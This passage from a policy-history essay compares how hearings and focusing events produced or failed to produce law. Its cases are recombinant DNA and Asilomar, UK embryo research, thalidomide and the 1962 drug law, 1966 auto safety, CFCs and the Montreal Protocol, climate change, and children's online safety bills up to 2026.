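By early 1977 a federal law looked likely. A committee of government agencies had recommended one in March, mainly to cover private companies, and President Carter's administration supported it. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed an independent commission with power over all recombinant DNA research. Paul Rogers of Florida led the effort in the House. Members introduced more than a dozen bills during that two-year Congress, but none passed.

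Scientists' opposition was one reason. Universities feared that a commission would approve experiments slowly and treat honest mistakes as offences. They also disliked the local rules that spread after Cambridge adopted its own, and they wanted federal law to override them, but Kennedy's bill would have let states and cities set stricter standards. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated much of the lobbying. The Gordon Conference on nucleic acids had sent out the first public warning about recombinant DNA in 1973. When it met in June 1977, 137 participants signed a letter warning Congress against heavy regulation.

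New evidence helped the opponents. Also in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and discussed K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. The strain had been kept in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. The specialists agreed that adding foreign genes would not make it cause an epidemic. That September, Cohen told senators about an experiment in which bacteria had joined pieces of foreign DNA by themselves. If similar exchanges happened in nature, scientists were not making something wholly new. Kennedy soon withdrew support for his bill, citing the new evidence.

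The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists made the evidence seem stronger than it was. The Falmouth specialists had agreed about epidemics, but some still worried that K-12 might pass foreign genes to hardier bacteria or make a harmful substance inside a person. Congress heard much less about those doubts. Critics also pointed out that Cohen had set up unusual conditions for his experiment. Wright's argument is strong for 1977, when the people supplying the evidence were also campaigning against the bills. Later experience gives the researchers more support, since nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research, although strict containment in the early years may be part of the reason.

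The NIH guidelines gave Congress a third reason not to pass a law. They already covered most of the country's recombinant DNA research, and companies said they would follow them voluntarily. By 1978 the main House bill did little more than extend the guidelines to every laboratory for two years. Two committees approved it, but it never reached the floor. That December the health department addressed two complaints without legislation by relaxing the guidelines and adding more members of the public to the committee that advised on them.

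Not every laboratory complied. In September 1977 *Science* reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had copied a rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA. A Senate subcommittee questioned them in November, but nobody had been hurt and the hearing did not revive the bills.

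These three reasons are hard to rank. The lobbying might have failed if the new results had pointed to greater danger, and the results might have mattered less if research had been going on without any rules. Downs's account of fading interest also fits, since nothing had happened to keep the public alarmed after 1976. Britain, meanwhile, made a binding rule without a new act of Parliament. Ministers issued regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 that required laboratories to notify the authorities of such experiments from August 1978.

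### Two readings of Asilomar

Many biologists remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility. Scientists had noticed a possible danger before it hurt anybody, stopped work, set strict rules and loosened them as the evidence improved. Berg later wrote in *Nature* that this openness won the public's trust, noting that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants. Scientists also knew enough to write workable rules quickly, whereas Congress was still arguing two years after the guidelines were published. Strict rules that experts can relax are close to what Collingridge recommended for a technology whose effects are uncertain.

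Kennedy held the opposite view well before he proposed his bill. In May 1975 he praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private." The activist group Science for the People had written to the conference with a similar objection, asking that laboratory workers and the public take part in the decisions.

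The conference's choice of topics supports Kennedy. At the start, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings as matters for another time. The participants then discussed how to do the research safely and hardly asked whether some of it should happen at all. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board, criticised scientists for narrowing a social question to one of laboratory safety. Wright adds that self-regulation helped researchers keep control of their field.

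The scientists could have been sincere under either reading. They could have worried about infection and also wanted to keep legislators out, and some participants said openly that they feared legislation if they did nothing. Their rules dealt well with the danger they understood best. Their expertise gave them no more right than anyone else to decide the questions they left out, and the Cambridge board's example suggests that outsiders could have taken part without stopping the research.

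### Embryo research in Britain

Britain gave outsiders much more say over research on human embryos. In 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist, Anne McLaren. In 1984 the majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing authority with a strong non-scientific membership. The limit was easy to understand, but it did not satisfy those who opposed all embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to ban such research, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. The threat led embryo researchers to organise, as the May-Johnson bill had led physicists to do,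 but the embryo researchers wanted a law because without one they might face a ban. They set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985 and spent five years explaining their work to MPs. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the 14-day limit binding, with prison for anyone who broke it.

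## Medicines, cars and the ozone layer: alarm followed by binding law

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, but it passed strict laws on medicines in 1962 and on cars in 1966. In the end, nobody in the House voted against either. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. In all three cases, somebody had worked out much of the remedy before the event that made politicians hurry.

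### Kefauver's hearings on drug prices

American drug law had already followed this pattern once. Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, recounts that Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in 1933 to strengthen the weak law of 1906. Congress spent years on hearings and revisions without passing it. In 1937 a company sold a new antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and 107 people died. The act Congress passed in June 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

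Twenty years later the main complaint about medicines was their price. The Federal Trade Commission reported on antibiotic makers' prices and patents in 1958 (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). In December 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the whole drug industry. His staff calculated that one company charged druggists 17.9 cents for a steroid tablet that cost about 1.6 cents to make. The company answered that the calculation left out research and selling costs. Doctors then testified that companies advertised drugs that worked badly or not at all, so the inquiry into prices also led to a proposal on effectiveness.

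The bill Kefauver introduced in April 1961 would have required proof that a new drug worked. It would also have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years, the provision the industry most wanted to stop.

President Kennedy's administration took little interest in the bill at first. Wilbur Cohen, the assistant health secretary in charge of legislation, described its progress in a National Library of Medicine interview, *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974). Schools and health insurance for older people took up nearly all his time in 1961, and he called Kefauver's patent clauses "problem number 37". In the spring of 1962, Kefauver's own subcommittee removed most of those clauses. Kennedy asked Cohen to work out a compromise on patents with Kefauver, but Cohen said he would do it only if the president ordered him to, because a deal with Kefauver would not win a single extra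 vote.

Cohen negotiated with the bill's opponents instead. James Eastland, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, told him to go into the next room and said he would accept anything the people there agreed on. The two who mattered were Peter Chumbris, a lawyer for the committee's Republicans, and Lloyd Cutler, who represented the drug companies. Nobody invited Kefauver, who found out about a meeting on 8 June when the Republican Everett Dirksen proposed twelve amendments from the talks. Kefauver denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Cohen, said the amendments had "sort of gutted the bill".

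Cohen replied that thousands of such meetings took place in Congress and that this one was meant to help Kefauver, who did not have the votes. Cohen was defending his own conduct eleven years later and had forgotten many details, but he was probably right about the votes. After two and a half years of public testimony, Kefauver still lacked a majority on the committee that controlled his bill. The health secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, soon told a House committee that he did not support the twelve amendments, and by early summer people following the bill expected it to fail.

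### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed at least 10,000 children before its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. In May 1962 the heart specialist Helen Taussig described the children's injuries to a House committee, but her testimony drew little public attention.

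On 15 July the *Washington Post* ran Kelsey's story on its front page. Kefauver's staff had alerted the reporter, Morton Mintz, to it. According to Capital & Main, industry lobbying had blocked Kefauver until then. On 1 August Kennedy sent the Senate seven amendments that tightened the bill again. The Senate passed the bill on 23 August, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's article.

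Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited the law to shock over thalidomide and gave no credit to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The shock explains why the law passed that autumn, but much less of its content. The law required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide had not shown a need for this requirement, because it worked well as a sedative and Kelsey had stopped it with powers from 1938. The requirement became law because it was already in Kefauver's bill when legislators wanted something to pass, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

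Other parts of the law addressed the problem more directly. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962 companies could distribute an experimental drug freely to qualified investigators as long as they labelled it experimental. The American company Merrell had sent thalidomide to about 1,200 doctors this way. The FDA counts 17 affected births in the United States, while Capital & Main puts the number at fewer than 50. After 1962 a company had to give the FDA evidence from animal tests before anyone tried a drug on people.

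Cohen also added an idea of his own. He had read the history of the 1938 act and noticed that Congress made major changes to drug law only about once in a generation, so he looked for a clause that would still matter in 20 or 30 years. He chose a requirement for good manufacturing practice, which the drug companies did not oppose. Cohen thought the earlier negotiations had been essential, because without them Congress could have passed a bill that dealt only with thalidomide.

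Kefauver got almost nothing on prices. The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962) called the bill a shadow of what he had wanted. KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu* reports that sixty years after his hearings, senators were preparing to question drug company heads about the same high prices and alleged patent abuses.

Historians disagree about how much the law changed. Greene and Podolsky (2012) write in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that it gave a "threadbare" FDA the authority to demand proof of effectiveness. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials began judging effectiveness during the 1950s and that the law largely confirmed this practice. Lehnhard's history partly supports Carpenter, since it describes the FDA considering effectiveness when it judged safety. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals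 & the Agency*, warns that telling the history of drug regulation through single tragedies hides this sort of slow change inside an agency.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* criticizes the law more harshly, calling it "crisis-driven regulatory panic". But Kefauver had proposed the effectiveness rule fifteen months before most Americans heard of thalidomide, so panic cannot explain the rule's origin. The paper's criticism of relying on rats and mice is fair, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in them and tests on them would have missed the danger.

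### A car safety bill before the scandal

Politicians had worried about road deaths for even longer. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation history, President Truman told a conference in 1946 that Congress could not be expected to stand by if the deaths continued. But Congress did little for the next twenty years. In 1965 about 49,000 people died on American roads. Carmakers blamed drivers and road conditions, and most state governments accepted this.

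Engineers already knew how to make cars safer. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how Ford advertised safety features in 1956 and the industry stopped promoting safety when the model sold poorly. In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an official in the Labor Department, and a young lawyer named Ralph Nader published separate articles on the dangerous design of American cars. From 1964, the law also required safety features in cars that the federal government bought, so officials had a set of standards to start from.

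Ribicoff, the former health secretary, was by then a senator from Connecticut. He opened hearings on traffic safety on 22 March 1965, eight months before Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared. His staff director was Jerome Sonosky, who had handled the drug bill for Cohen and attended the meeting that enraged Kefauver. Nader advised the subcommittee without pay while he wrote the book. At a hearing in July, Senator Robert Kennedy got General Motors (GM) executives to say that the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when its profit was $1.7 billion.

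Nader's book accused carmakers of ignoring dangers they knew about, and its first chapter attacked GM's Corvair, which he said was prone to spin and roll over. The book sold steadily but not spectacularly. On 10 February 1966 Nader told Ribicoff's subcommittee that cars should protect people even when a driver was careless or drunk. On 2 March President Johnson sent Congress a bill for federal safety standards.

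### How a hearing became the focusing event

Shortly before the book came out, GM had hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They asked people who knew him about his politics and why he was not married. The day after he testified, two men following him asked a guard in a Senate office building where he had gone. When Sonosky heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." Newspapers soon reported the story, and on 9 March GM admitted to what it called a routine investigation but denied harassing Nader.

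Ribicoff summoned GM's president, James Roche, to a nationally televised hearing on 22 March, where Nader was also a witness. The Auto Channel (2016) quotes Roche as holding himself "fully responsible" for what GM's officers had authorised. He apologised to Nader, denied some of the allegations and said he had known nothing about the investigation until the press reported it. Nader's book became a bestseller. He sued GM, which settled for $425,000 in 1970.

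About 130 people were dying on American roads every day, and no single crash had made Congress act. The hearing became the focusing event because millions could watch the head of the country's largest carmaker apologise to one of its critics. This discredited GM at a time when the industry was asking Congress to trust it. Viewers learned nothing new about how cars behave in a crash, and a 1972 government study found that the early Corvair was no more likely to roll over than similar cars.

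The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) says that Ribicoff's 11 hearings, with 46 witnesses, led directly to the safety bill. The Levin Center promotes congressional investigations, so it has a reason to put this strongly. The 1965 hearings may well have encouraged Johnson to act, but the spying scandal cannot have, because he sent his bill to Congress a week before GM's admission.

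The scandal probably made the law stronger. Johnson's proposal would not have required new safety features before the 1970 models, and Ribicoff asked whether Congress was going to watch 50 million more cars leave the factories without any safety rules. The final act required the first standards by the end of January 1967 and made companies tell buyers about defects. The trade paper *Automotive News* called it much stronger than anyone could have imagined fifteen months earlier. The House approved it by 365 to 0, and Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. The carmakers, who had hired Lloyd Cutler, the drug companies' lawyer in 1962, did avoid the criminal penalties that Nader wanted.

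Estimates of what the law achieved vary widely. The Levin Center repeats a claim by the Center for Auto Safety, a group Nader helped found, that the changes saved more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. That figure depends on the assumption that the death rate per mile would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level for almost half a century, although better roads and medical care would surely have reduced it. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the new agency met so much resistance in the courts that it gave up setting ambitious standards and mostly ordered recalls. They criticize how officials used the law, which doesn't contradict the evidence that seat belts and better steering columns saved many people.

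### A danger that existed only in calculations

The people who warned about the ozone layer could not identify anyone who had been harmed. Companies used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they are not poisonous and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. CFCs drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, one after another. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would lead to more skin cancer.

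A House subcommittee held hearings that December, less than six months after the paper, and Rowland and Molina explained their theory there. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said there was no proof that they were harmful but promised to stop making them if scientists showed that they were. History of Information's *Rowland & Molina Suggest that CFCs Deplete the Ozone Layer* repeats a report that DuPont's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale". Rowland answered that the industry's belief in the safety of CFCs was also only a hypothesis.

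The hearing put a useful promise on the record, but nobody had settled how much evidence would trigger it. Another House subcommittee held hearings on the research in May, June and July 1975, published as the House Science and Technology Committee's *Inadvertent modification of upper atmosphere* (1975). It was reasonable to want better evidence at that point, since nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone caused by CFCs. But CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so by the time anyone measured serious damage, much more would be unavoidable.

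### The aerosol ban

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-on deodorants or cheaper gases. Karim Ahmed writes in the preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001) that spray cans used more than two-thirds of the CFCs made worldwide in the 1960s and 1970s. In June 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

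Federal agencies moved more slowly. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for a ban because the commission thought the evidence insufficient. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but advised the government to wait before regulating. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still proposed a phase-out the next month. The safety commission changed its mind in November, while Japan and most European countries remained cautious, according to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*. EPA's *Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that the ban took effect on 15 October 1978. It covered nearly all sprays. The agencies imposed it under general laws on chemicals and consumer products, so Congress did not have to pass a law specifically about CFCs.

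After the ban, many Americans assumed the problem was over. But companies were selling more CFCs for refrigerators and air conditioners, and by the early 1980s production was rising again. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely. The science also seemed less alarming for a while. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent.

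### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss. The Nordic countries had already proposed international controls on CFCs in 1983, and in March 1985 governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to cutting CFCs.

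American companies also faced pressure at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA, which agreed to decide by late 1987 whether to impose more controls. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* reports that the agency's head, Lee Thomas, told a House subcommittee in March 1987 that ozone was a top priority, but that other countries might feel less pressure to join an agreement if the United States acted alone. American producers also had reason to prefer a treaty, because a national rule would not bind their foreign competitors. DuPont had come out in favour of international limits in September 1986, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

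On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, scientists published aircraft measurements that linked the ozone loss over Antarctica to chlorine. The protocol became binding in January 1989.

People who have studied the negotiations disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it had little effect on the talks, because nobody could yet explain it and the delegates relied on the general theory of ozone depletion. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made precaution persuasive even while its cause was uncertain. Litfin's argument seems more convincing, because even negotiators who left the hole out of their calculations could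 know that people at home had seen pictures of it.

### Why DuPont changed its position

In 2007 testimony about the treaty, DuPont said it had responded to rapid advances in the science. The dates partly support this. Three senators had written to remind DuPont's chairman of the 1974 promise, and early in March 1988, six months after the treaty, he was still telling them that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that the senators' letter had embarrassed a company proud of its reputation.

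DuPont also had little to lose by changing its position. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and the treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which a large company with good laboratories could develop. Some scholars consider these commercial interests the main reason DuPont changed its position. But profit alone does not explain why the company kept resisting deadlines. According to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry predictions, DuPont testified in January 1990 that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Industrial countries ended nearly all production by the start of 1996, and no such disruption followed.

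DuPont neglected research on substitutes when it expected no regulation and returned to it when regulation looked likely. This timing suggests that the prospect of rules, which scientific evidence made more likely, gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. Better substitutes then made stricter rules easier to accept. Governments could therefore agree to the first cuts before a replacement was ready.

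Politicians could also use hearings to attack the science. In September 1995 Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, chaired a House hearing on bills about the CFC ban and promised to "hear from both sides equally", AIP reports. Three weeks later Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By then industry had paid for most of the change to substitutes, and the ban went ahead.

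### How long each rule took

The table measures the time from the first hearing in each campaign and from the event that historians usually credit with forcing action.

| Rule | First hearing | Proposal | Event | Adopted | Time from first hearing | Time from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety law | December 1933 | 1933 | Poisonings, October 1937 | June 1938 | 4 years 6 months | 8 months |
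| Drug effectiveness law | December 1959 | April 1961 | Mintz's article, 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | 2 years 10 months | 87 days |
| Car safety law | 22 March 1965 | 2 March 1966 | GM's admission, 9 March 1966 | 9 September 1966 | Almost 18 months | 6 months |
| US aerosol ban | December 1974 | October 1976 | None | In force 15 October 1978 | 3 years 10 months | None |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1974 | 1983 | Ozone hole report, May 1985 | Signed September 1987 | 12 years 9 months | 2 years 4 months |

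The short times from the event depend on which event historians chose as the start, and they chose it already knowing the outcome. Counting from thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany would turn 87 days into more than ten months. Historians also choose which hearing counts as the first. Another House subcommittee had been holding hearings on car safety since 1956, so the car law could equally be said to have taken ten years.

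### Cases that ended in law

People remember these cases because they ended in law, so the cases can't show how often alarm leads to law. Even in the successful drug case, Kefauver sought rules on both effectiveness and prices in the same hearings and bill, but got only the effectiveness rules. The patent clauses meant to lower prices would have cost the companies far more, and the thalidomide story gave nobody a reason to care about them. Comparing these two proposals is better than comparing two technologies, because the senator, the industry and the year were the same.

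Binding law does not always require a disaster either. Lehnhard describes a House committee under James Delaney that held hearings on chemicals in food from 1950 to 1952 and recommended that companies test them for safety before they were used. The hearings later influenced a 1954 law on pesticides and a 1958 law on food additives.

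## Climate change and social media: many hearings, slow or weak law

Congress passed strong laws within three years of Estes Kefauver's hearings on medicines and Abraham Ribicoff's on cars. Some hearings on climate change and social media became just as famous, but Congress has never passed a law capping the country's carbon dioxide emissions. By December 2026 it had not agreed on a general law to make social media safer for children.

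### A hot day in June 1988

Scientists told congressional committees about global warming for years before most Americans heard of it. James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, testified to the Senate energy committee in November 1987, and few reporters noticed. When he testified there again on 23 June 1988, the story made news around the world. Grist's *A climate hero* describes 15 television cameras and a temperature of 101 degrees Fahrenheit (38 Celsius) in Washington.

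In his testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), Hansen concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that it was already strong enough to make summer heat waves more likely. The Associated Press reported at the time that he did not blame the greenhouse effect for the drought ruining American crops.

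The witness and the committee were the same on both occasions, so the weather probably explains much of the difference in attention. But Hansen also made a stronger claim in 1988, that scientists had already detected the warming. Tim Wirth, the Colorado Democrat who organised the hearing, may have chosen a hot day on purpose. His aide David Harwood recalled agreeing to find out when Washington would be really hot. The notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book on climate denial, cite a *Washington Post* article that disputes this and says the timetable for a bill determined the date.

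Within weeks several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, and George H. W. Bush promised to mobilise other countries against global warming if he became president. None of those bills passed. In 1990 Congress passed a climate law that organised research but did not limit emissions.

### From a treaty without limits to a vote of 95 to 0

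Scientists gave Congress a reason to wait. Meyer (2006), in *Intractable Debate*, compared three climate hearings held between 1991 and 2005. At the first, three scientists disagreed about how serious warming would be, but agreed that climate models could not yet guide policy but could in about ten years. Representative Don Ritter did not want to "put the policy cart before the science horse". One of the three scientists, Jerry Mahlman, gave almost the same testimony in 1995. Meyer concludes that such hearings add to the public record but do not settle disputes, though Meyer chose the three "somewhat haphazardly", so they may not be typical. Still, researchers who ask for more funding because the science is uncertain also help legislators who would rather not act.

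The United States joined the UN climate convention in 1992. Industrial countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but Bush's negotiators had made sure the target was not binding. The Senate approved the convention easily, and American emissions kept rising.

Governments then began negotiating binding limits, and they reached agreement at Kyoto in December 1997. On 25 July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or require cuts from the United States but not from developing countries. AIP's *Congress Takes Close Look at Upcoming Global Warming Conference* (1997) reports that members also used several hearings that autumn to voice concern about the American position. The only witness at one of them was Wirth, who had organised Hansen's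 hearing nine years earlier and was now a State Department official.

The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001, on the day of a House hearing on climate science, President George W. Bush came out against controls on carbon dioxide. AIP's *House Science Committee Hearing on Global Climate Change* (2001) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert of New York, called the decision "misguided and unjustified". The senior Democrat, Ralph Hall of Texas, praised it minutes later.

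### What scientists told Congress

Members of Congress who opposed action often said that scientists were divided. Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues (2015), in *Scientists’ views and positions on global warming and climate change*, checked whether the scientists who testified to Congress were divided. They examined 1,350 testimonies, 752 of them from scientists, given at 253 climate hearings between 1969 and 2007. The table covers only scientists who stated a view, in years when one party controlled both chambers.

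| Scientists' stated view | Democratic Congresses | Republican Congresses |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is happening | 89% of 300 testimonies | 77% of 93 |
| People are at least partly the cause | 85% of 182 | 76% of 63 |
| Government should act | 98% of 410 | 89% of 146 |

Most of the remaining scientists were unsure on the first two questions, and on the third the rest saw no need for new policies or opposed them. Of the 446 testimonies over the whole period in which scientists took a position, only nine denied that warming was happening. Republican Congresses heard from more sceptics, but a member of either party who listened to all the testimony would have heard a large majority of scientists agree. Lack of information therefore can't explain much of Congress's inaction.

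*Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) gives a less reassuring account of 37 major hearings between 1990 and 1997. It follows five well-known sceptics, most of them fellows of conservative think tanks. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, these five testified about as often as all the ordinary climate researchers together. But the sceptics testified only six times from 1995 to 1997, and in 1997 each group testified just once. In a bigger change, committees almost stopped inviting ordinary researchers, who gave 34 of 71 testimonies in 1992 but only 1 of 26 in 1997. Industry and its allies gave 14 of those 26.

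Press coverage changed in a similar way. In seven large newspapers, McCright and Dunlap found 33 articles from 1990 that cited at least one of five leading climate scientists, and 10 that cited at least one of the five sceptics. By 1996 the two groups were cited in about the same number of articles. Reporters who try to present both sides can easily make a small minority look like half the profession.

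The two studies are compatible, because Liu and colleagues averaged over 39 years and counted government and company scientists too. A committee can also choose an unrepresentative panel. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2017) criticized a House hearing that March for having three scientists with "contrarian" views, invited by the Republican majority, and one mainstream climate scientist, invited by the Democrats. According to AIP, the same committee's hearings became much less hostile to the scientific consensus when Democrats took over the House in 2019.

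McCright and Dunlap argue that the conservative movement played a "decisive role" in defeating the Kyoto treaty. The Senate vote makes this hard to accept in full. Every voting Democrat supported Byrd and Hagel's resolution, which objected to the cost and to the exemption for developing countries but did not question the science. McCright and Dunlap also list other causes, including lobbying by the fossil fuel industry, weak campaigning by environmental groups, and how slowly the problem develops.

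### What later climate law did and lost

Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, whose subcommittee had questioned the tobacco executives in 1994, wrote the bill that came closest to capping emissions. Companies would have needed permits to emit greenhouse gases, and the government would have issued fewer permits each year. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favour. Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats, but several of their senators came from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. Senate Democratic leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010 without a vote. That autumn Joe Manchin, the Democratic candidate for Senate in West Virginia, released a campaign advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the bill.

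Binding federal limits came from an older law instead. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act of 1970 covered greenhouse gases. The EPA found in 2009 that these gases endangered the public, and in 2010 it set limits for new cars, almost 22 years after Hansen's testimony. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and the limits on vehicles.

In 2022 Congress approved roughly $370 billion for clean energy and other climate measures, mostly as tax credits. Manchin, whose vote in the Senate could by then decide the matter, supported the law. No Republican voted for it, but Democrats passed it in the Senate by 51 to 50 under budget rules that don't require 60 votes. Republicans used the same rules in July 2025 to end many of the credits early.

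### Three famous hearings on social media

Mark Zuckerberg first testified to Congress in April 2018, after reports that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. He answered questions for about ten hours over two days. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could survive without charging its users, Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." People still cite the exchange as proof that legislators don't understand technology. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement, but Congress passed no general privacy law.

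Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave senators evidence they could not get from Zuckerberg. She had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which the *Wall Street Journal* began reporting on in September 2021. According to one company slide, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. On 5 October she testified to a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, who later chaired the first Senate hearing with Sam Altman. Four months after her testimony, Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act.

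In January 2024 the heads of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Josh Hawley pressed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to apologise to the families, and Zuckerberg stood and faced parents holding photographs of their dead children. Six months later the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3. House leaders never brought it to a vote, even though Elon Musk endorsed it in the final weeks, and it expired at the end of the year.

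### The Kids Online Safety Act in 2026

The argument in 2026 was mainly about the Senate bill's duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to design features that do not contribute to harms such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The House passed its own package without this clause in June by 267 to 117, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The House package would instead require companies to adopt reasonable policies against the harms. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

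A Senate committee approved the stronger bill in August. On 30 September, the day of the "Rogue AI" hearing, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Paul thought the duty of care would push companies to remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version. The bill had not passed by the end of the month. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) notes that any unfinished bill must start again in January. By then Blackburn will have left the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

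Congress did pass narrower laws. A 2018 law made websites liable for knowingly helping sex traffickers, and President Trump signed it on the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, but Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish real or faked intimate images of people without their consent. It also gave platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a complaint, a duty that took effect in May 2026. National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) notes that Congress enacted no new law on minors online that year, while states passed several and companies challenged many of them in court.

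Other countries went further. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets regulators fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover if they fail to reduce serious risks, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 10 per cent. In December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to keep out children under 16.

### Testing the explanations

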